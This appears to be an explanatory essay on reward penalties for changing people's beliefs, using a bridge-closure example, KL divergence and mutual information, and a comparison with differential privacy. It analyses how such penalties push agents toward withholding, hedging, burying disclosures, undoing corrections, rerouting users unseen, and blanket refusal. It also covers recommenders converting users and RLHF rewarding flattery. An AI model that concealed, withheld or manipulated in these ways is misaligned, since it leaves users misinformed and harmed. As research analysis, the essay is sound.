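# How penalties on changing people's beliefs lead AI agents to evade, withhold and offset

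## What it means to penalize an agent for changing beliefs

A belief-change penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward that lowers the reward the more the agent changes people's beliefs. It is meant to discourage manipulation by giving the agent less to gain from flattering, misleading or pressuring people. But informing people also changes their beliefs, so a penalty that depends only on the amount of change penalizes honest answers as well as lies.

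Suppose a user has to drive across a river tonight and can take the bridge or a detour. The bridge is the right choice if it is open, and the detour is right if the bridge is closed. The right choice is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one 0, and the agent's task reward equals the user's gain. The user's prior (the probability a person gives a claim before hearing from the agent) that the bridge is open is 0.6, so without help the user drives to the bridge. The agent knows the bridge is closed. If it says so and the user believes it, the probability drops from 0.6 to a posterior of 0, the user takes the detour, and the agent gets a reward of 1. The agent has also changed the user's belief by the largest amount possible from that prior.

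Depending on how heavily the penalty counts, any of four other responses may bring the agent more reward:

- It can say nothing, or decline to discuss traffic (withholding).
- It can remark that river crossings sometimes shut at this time of year, which is weaker than what it knows and leaves the user near 0.6 (hedging).
- It can put the closure at the bottom of a long list of travel notices that it predicts the user won't read (ineffective disclosure).
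- It can give the plain answer, wait until the user has taken the detour, and then call the closure report unreliable, so that the user's belief drifts back towards 0.6 (offsetting).

If the agent stays silent, speaks vaguely or leaves a notice the user doesn't read, the user goes to a closed bridge. An agent that offsets gets the user across the river but leaves them misinformed afterwards.

### Side effects and impact penalties

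The penalty adapts an older idea from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by giving it a number, the reward, for what it does. The agent learns whatever behaviour brings the highest total. A designer who wants a robot to carry boxes writes a reward for delivered boxes and forgets the vase that stands in the way, so a robot that breaks the vase loses nothing. Researchers call such changes side effects. No designer can list everything that ought to stay as it is. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the common shortcut, which is to penalize large changes of any kind, on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they like them. Most of the published proposals fit one general form:

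reward = specified reward − λ × d(actual state, baseline state)

The specified reward is whatever the designer wrote down for the task. The designer then has to choose a baseline, a deviation measure d and a weight λ.

The penalty compares the actual state with a baseline. An inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. A stepwise baseline takes the agent's past actions as given and assumes it does nothing from the present step on. Researchers introduced it because an agent penalized against the inaction baseline can gain by undoing its own work. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing is not always a safe comparison, for example when the agent is driving a car on a highway. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object to using a person's initial beliefs as the baseline,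 because people change even when nobody manipulates them, often for the better. Suppose the radio will announce the bridge closure at six o'clock. If the baseline is the user's starting belief of 0.6, the agent loses reward once the user hears the news from any source, so it would gain by keeping the user away from the radio. An inaction baseline already includes the announcement, so if the agent tells the user at ten to six, the user's belief no longer deviates from the baseline by five past. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how far a system may shift people's preferences, and suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education.

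The deviation measure turns the difference between the actual and baseline states into a number. For a yes-or-no belief, the simplest measure is the absolute difference between two probabilities, which is 0.6 for the plain answer about the bridge. Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It gives log₂(1/0.4), about 1.32 bits, for the posterior measured against the prior. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the user now gives probability zero to something that used to have 0.6. The designer must also decide what to measure. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) points out that people can strengthen or weaken a belief without changing their final decision. A user who goes from 0.6 to 0.95 takes the same road as before, so a measure on choices gives 0 and a measure on probabilities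 gives 0.35. None of these numbers depends on whether the new belief is true. Lindner and colleagues describe a physical counterpart, a chemical plant whose penalty counts the mass of waste it releases. The controller chooses the reaction with the least waste, even if that waste is mostly toxic and another reaction would have produced only harmless gas.

The weight λ sets how heavily deviation counts against task reward. It also converts units, since differences in probability and points of task reward share no natural scale. With the absolute difference as measure and the prior as baseline belief, the plain answer about the closed bridge earns 1 − 0.6λ and silence earns 0, so the agent does better to answer when λ is below about 1.67 and to keep quiet when it is above. If the weight is too small, the agent still gains by causing harmful effects, and if it is too large, the agent stops doing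 its job. Lindner and colleagues relay a warning from Armstrong and Levinstein that the useful range between these can be very small and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but lowering it in fixed steps can skip the useful range and turn an inert agent into a harmful one. Kanwal and Tran instead cap the cumulative shift in preferences and the shift at any single step. The two approaches are related, because a penalty weight corresponds mathematically to the Lagrange multiplier of an implied cap.

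### Beliefs as part of the state

To apply the general form to beliefs, a designer has to count them as part of the state. Kanwal and Tran do this explicitly. Their model has a world state, a preference state and a belief state (the person's internal picture of the world), and the agent's action can alter all of them at the next step. So can the way the system presents information or frames options, which they represent separately from the action itself. With beliefs in the state, the belief-change penalty reads:

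reward = task reward − λ × d(actual belief, baseline belief)

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines the changes that such a penalty acts on. An epistemic effect is a change that a sequence of actions causes in someone's knowledge or beliefs. It is an epistemic side effect if the agent's objective did not explicitly specify it. A person can lose knowledge without changing their mind, because knowledge has to be true. If someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the owner still believes the cake is there, but that belief is now false.

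They give examples of three kinds of negative epistemic side effect. An AI system can create false beliefs by stating falsehoods, by acting in ways that onlookers misread, or by changing the world without people's knowledge. It can create ignorance, as when a robot moves objects to places nobody knows about. It can also do harm by creating true beliefs, which a rule against stating falsehoods would not prevent. In their example, Bob wrongly thinks the mall is closed, his virtual assistant correctly tells him that it is open, and he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

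Under this definition, the user's new belief about the bridge is also a side effect. The task reward depends on the route the user takes and not on what the user thinks, although the agent can get them onto the right road only by changing what they think. Impact penalties also assume that people already have things the way they want them, which fits beliefs poorly. Someone who asks whether the bridge is open is dissatisfied with the belief they have, whereas it may be reasonable to suppose that people have put their vases where they want them.

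In small kitchen simulations, Klassen and colleagues reward a robot according to how well a person can be expected to do afterwards. They do not propose a penalty for changing beliefs, and their reward offers no direct way to penalize a false belief that does not make the person do worse. They list modeling beliefs explicitly as an open problem. They also mention an earlier reward function, from work on human-robot interaction, that encourages an agent to keep a person's belief stable. Its designers did not intend it for safety, and Klassen and colleagues caution that stable beliefs may be undesirable while the world is changing. For example, if a bridge closed an hour ago, a person who believes it is open needs to change that belief.

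### The case for penalizing all influence

The main reason to want the penalty, despite these problems, is that agents whose reward depends on human reactions can gain by changing the humans. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person's cognitive state, including beliefs, preferences and emotions, as something the agent's actions can alter. The person evaluates each step from the state they are in at that moment, which is roughly what happens when a recommender system optimizes for clicks. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the agent gets a reward of −100 the first time it shows him one. That showing turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and every later one earns the agent 100, so over three or more steps it gets the most reward by converting him. A shorter planning horizon removes this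 particular incentive, but not the incentive to show clickbait, which earns its reward within a single step.

Asking people to judge the results afterwards does not solve the problem either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for tuning chatbots, trains a model on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues argue that it can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or hidden information. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) calls the same danger feedback tampering, where the agent manipulates a person into giving it more positive feedback.

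One remedy would be to penalize only manipulation, but this requires a definition of manipulation that a training system can apply. Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort the existing definitions along four axes and find problems with each.

- **Incentives:** does changing people raise the reward the system receives in training? A system may never act on such an incentive, and a language model can pick up manipulative habits from its training text without one.
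- **Intent:** is the behaviour part of something like a plan? Researchers have no agreed way to measure this, and leaving it out means counting accidents as manipulation.
- **Covertness:** how far is the person unaware of the influence? It is unclear what they would have to be unaware of, since few people understand how any AI system was trained.
- **Harm:** does the influence leave the person worse off? For shifts in political opinion, say, any answer takes a side.

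True statements can also manipulate people. For example, someone can keep a nervous traveller off a plane by mentioning real, recent crashes. But broad definitions of manipulation cover too much. Kenton and colleagues count a person's response as manipulated if it benefits the agent and came about because the person's deliberation was bypassed, their mental state was faulty or they were under pressure. They concede that this definition can include jokes and moving stories.

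The more recent *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason, but still measures outcomes by belief change. It calls the standards for evaluating manipulation "nascent". In experiments with 10,101 participants, the researchers asked people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a Google model, and compared the change with that of a control group who read information cards. They called the result "persuasive efficacy" because the change may come from legitimate arguments as well as manipulative ones. They also counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, but the count did not consistently predict how much people changed.

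A penalty on all influence works within that limitation and needs no definition of manipulation. It covers the plane crashes as well as outright lies, and nobody has to decide which opinions Bob should hold. Carroll and colleagues list heavy penalties on influence as one possible way to remove an agent's incentive to manipulate, and they note that some researchers already classify all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it is harmful. Such a penalty might interfere very little with the work of a robot that stacks shelves.

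Such a penalty makes an agent much less useful when its job is to change people's beliefs. Their counterexample is a system that orders maths exercises so that students learn more, which would be useless if it did not influence what students believe. People can also sincerely ask to be influenced. The 2024 paper tests a strict constraint that requires the person's cognitive state to develop exactly as it would have without the agent. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, the only optimal policy left is to do nothing. But doing nothing can also be wrong. Kenton and colleagues deliberately allow withholding a signal to count as deception, because they think people should be able to expect cooperation from an aligned system.

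### Who computes the penalty, and from what

The training system computes the penalty along with the rest of the reward, and it needs two quantities that nobody can observe directly. The first is what the person believes now. Klassen and colleagues call beliefs largely unobservable, and in Kanwal and Tran's model the system must infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. The second is what the person would have believed under the baseline, which never occurs for that person once the agent has spoken. A control group like the one Akbulut and colleagues used gives an average over many people, not what the user about to drive to the bridge would have believed.

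Both therefore require a predictive model of human belief, which could be a separate program or part of the agent. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently advanced language model could be asked what people would believe in a given situation. They also warn that formal models tend to idealize people. Classical epistemic logic, for example, assumes that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs, whereas real people miss inferences, forget things and hold conflicting beliefs.

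Since the agent's reward includes the predicted change, errors in the predictor become part of what the agent optimizes. But a more accurate predictor does not necessarily make the agent behave better. For the closure notice at the bottom of the long list, a crude predictor that treats every item as read predicts a belief change of 0.6, and the agent receives the full penalty for a notice that helps nobody. A predictor that models reading realistically predicts a change near zero, so the agent is penalized no more for burying the notice than for leaving it out.

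## Why a penalty on belief change is a penalty on information

The case against the penalty rests on four premises:

1. Information helps a person by changing beliefs that the person then acts on.
2. The penalty rises with the size of the change.
3. The penalty is the same whether the change brings the person closer to the truth or takes them further from it.
4. The agent gives up task reward whenever this saves it more in penalty.

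If all four hold, the agent tells people less than it would without the penalty, even when they would be better off knowing more. But each has exceptions, and a designer who wants to keep the penalty can try to work within them.

### Help that bypasses belief

An agent can sometimes help without informing anyone. If it controls the car's navigation, it can send the user over the detour, and the user gets across the river whatever they think about the bridge. One of the kitchen simulations by Klassen and colleagues works this way. A robot takes utensils and dishes out of two cupboards to cook a meal, and a person who can't see what it did comes in later to fetch the dishes. With an ordinary reward, the robot leaves everything in the nearest cupboard and the person loses 7 points searching. When the reward also counts the person's expected performance, the robot loses 4 points putting everything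 back, and the person loses nothing. The person's belief about the dishes was out of date for a while, and the robot made it accurate again by changing the kitchen.

A belief-change penalty would not have taught the robot to do this. Until the person opens the cupboard, they still believe the dishes are in their usual place. If the penalty is applied when the agent leaves the kitchen, the agent is not penalized for moving the dishes, but it would be penalized for telling the person about the move.

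The exception also gives the agent a reason to act without explaining, because explaining lowers its reward and acting does not. The user on the detour then has no way to check the decision, and will drive to the closed bridge the next time they are in a different car. People also learn from what they see others do. Klassen and colleagues give the example of someone who sees another person pick up the car keys and infers that the person is going out. A user who notices the detour may likewise infer that the bridge is closed, which counts as a belief change. A penalty meant to prevent manipulation is therefore smallest when the agent reroutes the user without their noticing.

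Often only the person being helped can do the task. A patient has to decide about an operation, and a student has to learn the algebra. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support their users' agency, includes one on correcting misinformation. A simulated user sends a dense paragraph containing one false claim, without asking for anything, and the test checks whether the assistant corrects the claim. To correct a real user in this way, an assistant has to try to change what the user believes.

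### What a true answer costs

To put a price on the correction, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the deviation measure and the prior as the baseline. If p(x) is the probability the person gave to answer x before hearing the agent and q(x) the probability afterwards, the divergence of posterior from prior is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.693 nats, so the 1.32 bits for the plain answer about the bridge are 0.916 nats.

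Suppose the person becomes certain of the true answer. Then q is 1 for that answer and 0 for every other, so the only term left in the sum is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the person had assigned to that answer. The divergence is therefore −ln p.

| Probability the person gave the truth | Divergence, −ln p | Absolute difference, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
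| 0.4 (the bridge user) | 0.916 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 0.99 |

The penalty is largest for correcting the most mistaken people. If someone gave the truth a probability p of 0.01, making them certain of it carries about 44 times the penalty for someone who started at 0.9, and each further tenfold drop in p adds 2.303. A penalty on the absolute difference in probability would rank people in the same order but never exceed 1. Even moving the person at 0.01 only as far as 0.5 carries a penalty of 1.61, more than twice the penalty for making an undecided person certain.

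The divergence here also measures how much accuracy the person has gained. A common score for a forecast's inaccuracy is −ln of the probability it gave to the true outcome. By this score, the person's inaccuracy fell from −ln p before the answer to 0 after it. With λ = 1, the agent therefore loses one unit of reward for every unit of accuracy the person gains.

Real people are not ideal reasoners, so whether more information moves them further has to be tested. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and several groups of people, including champion debaters, argue for policy positions in text chats, and counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation. Across 13 conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in how far people moved. When the researchers made the AI write at human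 length and speed, it went from about 37 claims per conversation to about 12, its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 percentage points, and people's ratings of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points. Thirteen conditions are few, and the restriction changed the length and speed of the messages as well as the number of claims, so this does not prove that the claims caused the change in attitudes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) estimated the same relationship across randomly assigned prompts, which rules out some alternative explanations. If the relationship holds, an agent penalized for moving people's attitudes can easily move them less by stating fewer facts.

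### The average penalty equals the information conveyed

The price of a single answer depends on what the answer turns out to be. To see what a whole way of answering costs, average the penalty over everything the agent might say. Write P(x) for the listener's prior, P(m) for the probability of hearing message m, and P(x|m) for the listener's belief after hearing it. The average divergence is

Σ P(m) Σ P(x|m) ln [P(x|m) / P(x)]

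Since P(m) times P(x|m) is the joint probability P(x,m), this can be rewritten as

Σ P(x,m) ln [P(x,m) / (P(x) P(m))]

which is the definition of the mutual information between the fact and the message, the standard measure of how much one variable tells us about another. As *Proof that Mutual Information Is Symmetric* (2020) notes, it is never negative and is zero only if the two are independent. So the average penalty is zero only if the messages tell the listener nothing about the fact, and λ is a price per nat of information.

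In the bridge example, an agent that always answers correctly conveys 0.673 nats on average to a user with a prior of 0.6. An agent whose reports are right only 80% of the time conveys 0.186 nats and incurs a penalty a little over a quarter as large. This suggests that a partial answer may be a good trade-off for the agent.

Statisticians have for decades designed experiments to maximize this quantity. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied it to experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. When two messages bring the same task reward, an agent under the penalty instead picks the one for which the quantity is lower.

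The identity requires the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but a designer can use another measure. Roche and Shogenji, in *Information and Inaccuracy*, raise a related problem. If mutual information is interpreted as divergence between beliefs, how much information a message carries depends on the measure of divergence chosen. They propose interpreting mutual information as a reduction in expected inaccuracy instead. Using another measure changes the size of the penalty, but as long as the measure is zero only when beliefs stay the same, every message that tells the listener something still has a positive average penalty. With the absolute difference, the average penalty for the correct answer about the bridge is 0.48.

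The average penalty also depends on how often the bridge is actually open. The calculation assumes that it is open on 60% of nights, as the user thinks. If it is open on only 20%, the average penalty for correct answers is 0.835 nats. It would be 0.500 nats with a user who knew the true frequency, so the user's misconception adds 0.335. An agent is therefore penalized more per conversation, on average, for giving the same correct answers to people who are systematically wrong about something.

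### The same price for truths and lies

If someone is 90% sure of the truth, a lie that makes them certain of the opposite incurs a penalty of −ln 0.1, or 2.303. A correct answer to someone who is 90% sure of a falsehood incurs the same penalty. Telling that second person they were right, which makes them certain of the falsehood, incurs a penalty of only 0.105. Agreeing with people's existing mistakes is one of the least penalized things the agent can do, so the penalty gives little protection against flattery.

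There is only limited evidence that lies tend to move people further than truths do. If they did, the penalty would fall mainly on lies without anyone having to identify them. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasive impact. Listeners were also poor at telling the two apart, with almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

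In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask a chatbot for everyday advice and recorded their agreement with a related statement before and after. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to steer them. The researchers then ran existing automated tests for manipulation and dishonesty on the conversations and compared the scores with the absolute change in agreement. A rating of truthfulness correlated with that change at 0.004, and three detectors of lying and manipulation at between −0.022 and 0.039. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a significant correlation, at 0.137. A language model did the rating, and many of the statements were matters of opinion, such as whether AI tools can help students learn, so better judges and more factual questions might give a clearer relationship. On these results, though, the size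 of a person's belief change is almost no help in judging whether the chatbot was honest with them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* offers the best evidence for defenders of the penalty. In its most persuasive models, the density of claims rose disproportionately and their accuracy fell disproportionately. A penalty on persuasion would have reduced the falsehoods in those conversations, along with the facts.

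### Signed and unsigned change

All the measures so far are unsigned. They count a move from 0.6 to 0.8 the same as a move from 0.6 to 0.4, or nearly the same in the case of the divergence. A signed measure keeps the direction, so moves up and down can cancel when averaged. Penalizing the average signed change therefore seems to avoid penalizing information, because under Bayesian updating (revising beliefs by the rules of probability), the average of a person's possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they think each one is, equals their prior.

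Σ P(m) P(x|m) = P(x)

Before asking a trustworthy agent, the user with a prior of 0.6 that the bridge is open expects to end up at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. The answer is certain to move their belief, by 0.48 on average, but the upward and downward shifts cancel in expectation: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. An agent that says the bridge is open every night, whatever the facts, moves users who trust it up by 0.4 each time. A penalty on the average signed shift would therefore apply to this agent but not to the honest one.

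However, the agent, unlike the user, knows that the bridge is closed tonight, so it expects an honest answer to shift the user's belief by −0.6. If the training system computes the penalty one conversation at a time, the signed shift is as large in magnitude as the unsigned one, and using the signed shift no longer has an advantage.

Shifts in belief cancel again when averaged over many conversations, but only if people's priors match the real frequencies. If the bridge is open on 20% of nights and users think it's 60%, honest answers lower their belief by 0.4 on average. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish correcting a widespread misconception from running a persuasion campaign. It also misses some lies. If the bridge is open on half of all nights and users know this, an agent that always says the opposite of the truth produces an average shift of zero while sending everyone to the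 wrong road.

Signed and absolute measures of belief change can give very different results for the same experiment. In the study by Shen and colleagues, the median signed change was close to zero, while the average absolute change was nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale. Hackenburg and colleagues report movement towards the position the speaker was arguing for, which suits a study of advocacy. But when a person asks a question and an assistant answers it honestly, usually neither is arguing for a position.

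### Can a small weight solve the problem?

A designer might set λ low enough that the penalty rarely matters. This works well for a single question where the right choice is worth 1. With λ = 0.1, the penalty exceeds the gain only for people who had given the truth a probability below about 1 in 22,000.

A small λ works less well for answers that contain many facts, because the divergences add up when the facts are independent. Suppose a tenant wants to understand a lease, and there are 15 points on which they would have been right only half the time. Explaining all of them incurs a penalty of 15 × 0.693 × 0.1, or 1.04, so if understanding the lease is worth 1, the agent does better to leave something out. Even the smallest λ also suppresses information that doesn't change what the person does. If the bridge is open and the user was going to take it anyway, confirming this incurs a penalty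 of 0.051 and adds nothing to the task reward.

The larger problem is that a penalty big enough to deter manipulation can also deter correction. Suppose an agent could gain 1 by making someone who is 90% sure of the truth certain of the opposite. The penalty deters this only if its weight λ is above 1/2.303, or about 0.434. At that weight, the agent also won't correct someone who is 90% sure of a falsehood, if the correction is worth 1. With λ = 0.1, it would make the correction but also tell the lie.

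A penalty can stop the lie without stopping the correction if the agent gains less from manipulation than from honest help. If the lie is worth only 0.2, any λ between 0.087 and 0.434 stops the lie and leaves the correction worthwhile. This is a real defence of the penalty, and it may well apply to an assistant that has little to gain from what its users believe. But people who worry about manipulation usually have in mind systems with a lot to gain from it, such as one that earns money for every user it talks into a purchase. For those systems, every λ that stops the lie also stops the correction.

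A designer could try to avoid the trade by telling the agent to prioritize completing the task and to limit belief change only when choosing among ways to complete it. This guarantees that the user takes the detour but not that they learn the bridge is closed, because they would take the detour even if they thought the bridge was only slightly more likely to be closed than open.

These calculations assume an agent that weighs reward against penalty precisely, but trained systems only approximate this and may respond to a penalty more crudely. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It studied language-model agents that do each other favours, sometimes at the expense of a team that isn't present. A penalty on favours that harmed the absent team reduced the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also did fewer favours, 70.5% instead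 of 77.5%, and the success rate of those who had asked for help dropped by the same amount. The experiment didn't involve beliefs, but its penalty reduced helpfulness despite targeting only harmful favours, and a penalty on all belief change is much less selective.

### Can the penalty cover only a few topics?

Another way to limit the damage is to penalize belief change only where manipulation is a serious concern, for example on political questions. The agent can then talk freely about bridges. The argument still applies within those topics, because people need facts there too. A voter may want to know how a candidate voted on a particular bill, and telling them may change their opinion of the candidate.

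The penalized topic is also hard to separate from other topics. The average penalty is now the mutual information between the agent's message and the penalized topic, and messages about other topics can also carry information about it. Suppose a bridge is closed because the city council skipped an inspection. An agent penalized for changing political opinions can say that the bridge is closed, but is penalized for saying why. It therefore has a reason to leave out the explanation, even though the user asked only about traffic.

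Whether a message bears on a topic depends on what the listener already knows. A user who has read that the council was responsible for inspections may draw the political conclusion from the closure alone. The agent would have to know this about the user to predict its penalty, and nobody can list in advance subjects that are safe for every listener. Database privacy researchers faced the same problem and proved how general it is.

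### A precedent from database privacy

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed, as a standard for published statistics, that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without that access. This standard is close to a belief-change penalty with an inaction baseline and an unlimited weight, applied to beliefs about individuals. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet it.

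In her example, the exact height of the radio presenter Terry Gross is a secret, and a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities. Someone who knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can then work out her height. Without the database, they would have learned very little from that fact. This is true whether or not Gross is in the database.

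The general proof constructs such a remark for any useful database. A simple version uses one fact. Imagine a note that says Alice is in hospital if and only if the bridge is open. To someone who thinks the bridge is as likely open as closed, the note gives no information about Alice. Once they find out about the bridge, they know where she is. Dwork extends this as follows:

- Someone with access to the whole database chooses a secret in it, written as a string of bits.
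- They work out what an analyst will learn from the published statistics, and turn those answers into a string of nearly random bits of the same length.
- They use the random string to scramble the secret, and give the analyst the scrambled version along with the method for producing the string.
- The scrambled version is useless on its own. An analyst who also has the statistics can reproduce the random string and recover the secret.

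The construction also works if the database adds noise to its statistics, provided the analyst still learns approximately the right answers. It fails only if the analyst learns nothing from the statistics that they couldn't have predicted, as when the database returns a blank page.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give a fuller proof and conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". The proof shows that at least one adversary can exploit a given database, but they call this adversary "arguably contrived" and do not think people should give up on limiting disclosure. The result also concerns a ban on learning, whereas a belief-change penalty with a finite weight only discourages it, so the result does not prove that every such penalty fails. It does show that controlling which subjects an agent talks about can't guarantee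 that a listener learns nothing about a given topic, because a listener with the right background knowledge can connect almost any useful fact to almost any other.

Dwork explains that encryption can inform a recipient while revealing nothing to an eavesdropper, because only the recipient has the key. A public database can't do this, because the person who should learn from it is also the person who might learn too much. An assistant's user is in the same position, since the designer wants both to inform them and to protect them from influence.

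Dwork's answer was to change the comparison. Instead of comparing a world with the database to a world without it, differential privacy compares the database with a version that leaves out one person's record. A randomized method K of publishing results satisfies the definition if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

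The number ε sets how strict the guarantee is. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record makes any result at most about 10.5% more likely. People may still learn Gross's height, but not because her record is in the data. For a simple count, where one person can change the total by at most 1, random noise on the scale of 1/ε is enough. With ε = 0.1, the noise is about 10, which hardly matters in a count of a million people. The protection is weaker for groups. Adding or removing ten people's records can make a result up to 2.72 times as likely, compared with 1.105 times for one person.

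A similar change to a belief-change penalty would use a baseline in which the user still gets the facts, instead of one in which the agent says nothing. For example, the baseline could be what the user would have believed after hearing the same answer from a source with no interest in their decision. The penalty would then apply to any pressure or slant the agent adds, but not to the fact itself.

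The comparison with privacy is only partial, however. Differential privacy works because analysts want to know about a population, and one individual barely affects a large total, so noise can hide individuals and still leave the total useful. The user at the river wants to know a single fact, and with the original baseline, the penalty applies to their belief about that same fact. Enough noise to keep their belief unchanged would leave them without an answer.

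## Silence, refusal and concealment

If the baseline is inaction, silence carries no penalty, because the user's belief then matches the baseline belief. The user may drive to a closed bridge, but that affects only the task reward. So the agent speaks only when speaking gains it more task reward than it loses in penalty.

### Which users the agent leaves uncorrected

Suppose the agent can only tell the full truth or say nothing, and the deviation measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the probability the user gives to the truth about the bridge, telling the truth produces a divergence of −ln p. The user then takes the right road, and the agent's total reward is 1 + λ ln p, which is below 1. If the agent says nothing, the user acts on their existing belief, so the agent earns 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5.

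The agent therefore never speaks to a user whose p is above 0.5. To the others it speaks only if 1 + λ ln p is greater than 0, which means

p > e^(−1/λ)

With λ = 0.5, the threshold is e^(−2), or about 0.135.

| Probability the user gives the truth | Reward for the truth | Reward for silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | Silence, right road |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 1 | Silence, right road |
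| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0 | Truth, right road |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | Truth, right road |
| 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 | Silence, wrong road |
| 0.01 | −1.30 | 0 | Silence, wrong road |

The agent leaves the most mistaken users uncorrected. It warns someone who is 80% sure that a closed bridge is open, but not someone who is 95% sure. Raising the weight λ leaves more users without a warning. At λ = 1 the threshold is 0.37, and when λ is above about 1.44 the threshold passes 0.5, so the agent tells nobody anything.

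Higher stakes shrink the group that the agent fails to warn. If the right choice is worth 3 instead of 1, the threshold at λ = 0.5 falls to e^(−6), about 0.0025, and the agent warns nearly everyone who needs it. But this works only if the designer has included the stakes in the task reward. If the bridge has collapsed and the task reward still counts a wrong turn as a loss of 1, the agent warns no more people than it would if the bridge were closed for painting.

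Which users the agent corrects also depends on how the change in belief is measured. If the measure is the absolute difference in probability, the penalty cannot exceed λ, so at any weight below 1 the agent corrects every user who would otherwise take the wrong road. At λ = 1.5, it again fails to correct the most mistaken users, those who give the truth a probability below one third. A designer who wants to protect badly misinformed people therefore has a reason to avoid the divergence, though a bounded measure also limits the penalty for the worst lie.

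### What users can infer from silence

The calculation assumes that the user learns nothing from the agent's silence, which may be false for someone who uses the agent often. At λ = 0.5, if the user's prior is 0.6, the agent warns them on nights when the bridge is closed and says nothing when it is open. After a month, the user can take silence to mean that the bridge is open.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how far this kind of inference can go. For example, used-car sellers might hold inspection certificates with grades from 1 to 5. If buyers assume that a car is average, a 3, when its seller shows no certificate, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing theirs. The remaining cars average 2, so sellers with a 3 show theirs too. The average falls to 1.5, sellers with a 2 follow, and only sellers with a 1 still show nothing. Economists call this unravelling.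 It requires that sellers can prove what they claim at no cost, that buyers know every seller has a certificate, and that every seller wants buyers to think well of the car.

Unlike the sellers, an agent under a belief-change penalty gains when the user's belief stays the same. Whether it is penalized for an informative silence depends on which inaction baseline the designer chose. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare the actual world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make the comparison well defined, they imagine that the start signal passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. Later work mostly uses a baseline in which the agent is present but does nothing. Lindner and colleagues note this difference and point out that an agent's mere presence can have effects.

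The agent can be penalized for silence if the baseline is what the user would believe without it. In that case, the user would assign a probability of 0.6 to the bridge being open. If they take the agent's silence as proof that the bridge is open, that probability rises to 1, a divergence of 0.511. The agent then incurs a penalty every night, whether it speaks or not.

If the baseline is a present but silent agent, silence incurs no penalty, however much it conveys. The penalty for warning also rises, because the user would otherwise have taken silence as good news. If the agent warned on every closed night, silence would make the user certain that the bridge was open, and a warning would have an infinite divergence from that baseline. The agent would then do better by omitting some warnings. But if it omitted many, silence would tell the user little, and warning would again be the better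 option. The two options are equally good for the agent when silence leaves the user believing there is a 13.5% chance that the bridge is closed, which happens when the agent warns on about 77% of closed nights. On the remaining 23%, the agent incurs no penalty, even though the user drives to a closed bridge with 86% confidence that it is open, compared with 60% if they had never had the agent.

These figures depend on the user knowing how often the agent warns. Someone who asks once, or who doesn't know what the agent can look up, learns much less from its silence. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops when the speaker may have no information. If the agent checks the bridge on only half of all nights and warns whenever it finds the bridge closed, its silence raises the user's belief that the bridge is open from 0.6 to only 0.75. An agent that decides whether to check can keep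 its silence ambiguous by rarely checking.

### Refusing across the board

The other way to keep silence uninformative is to give the same response whatever the facts are. Governments do this when they neither confirm nor deny reports of a secret operation. The reply protects a secret only if they also give it when there is no operation. Similarly, if the agent refuses to discuss the bridge on nights when it is closed, it must also refuse when the bridge is open and the answer would be good news.

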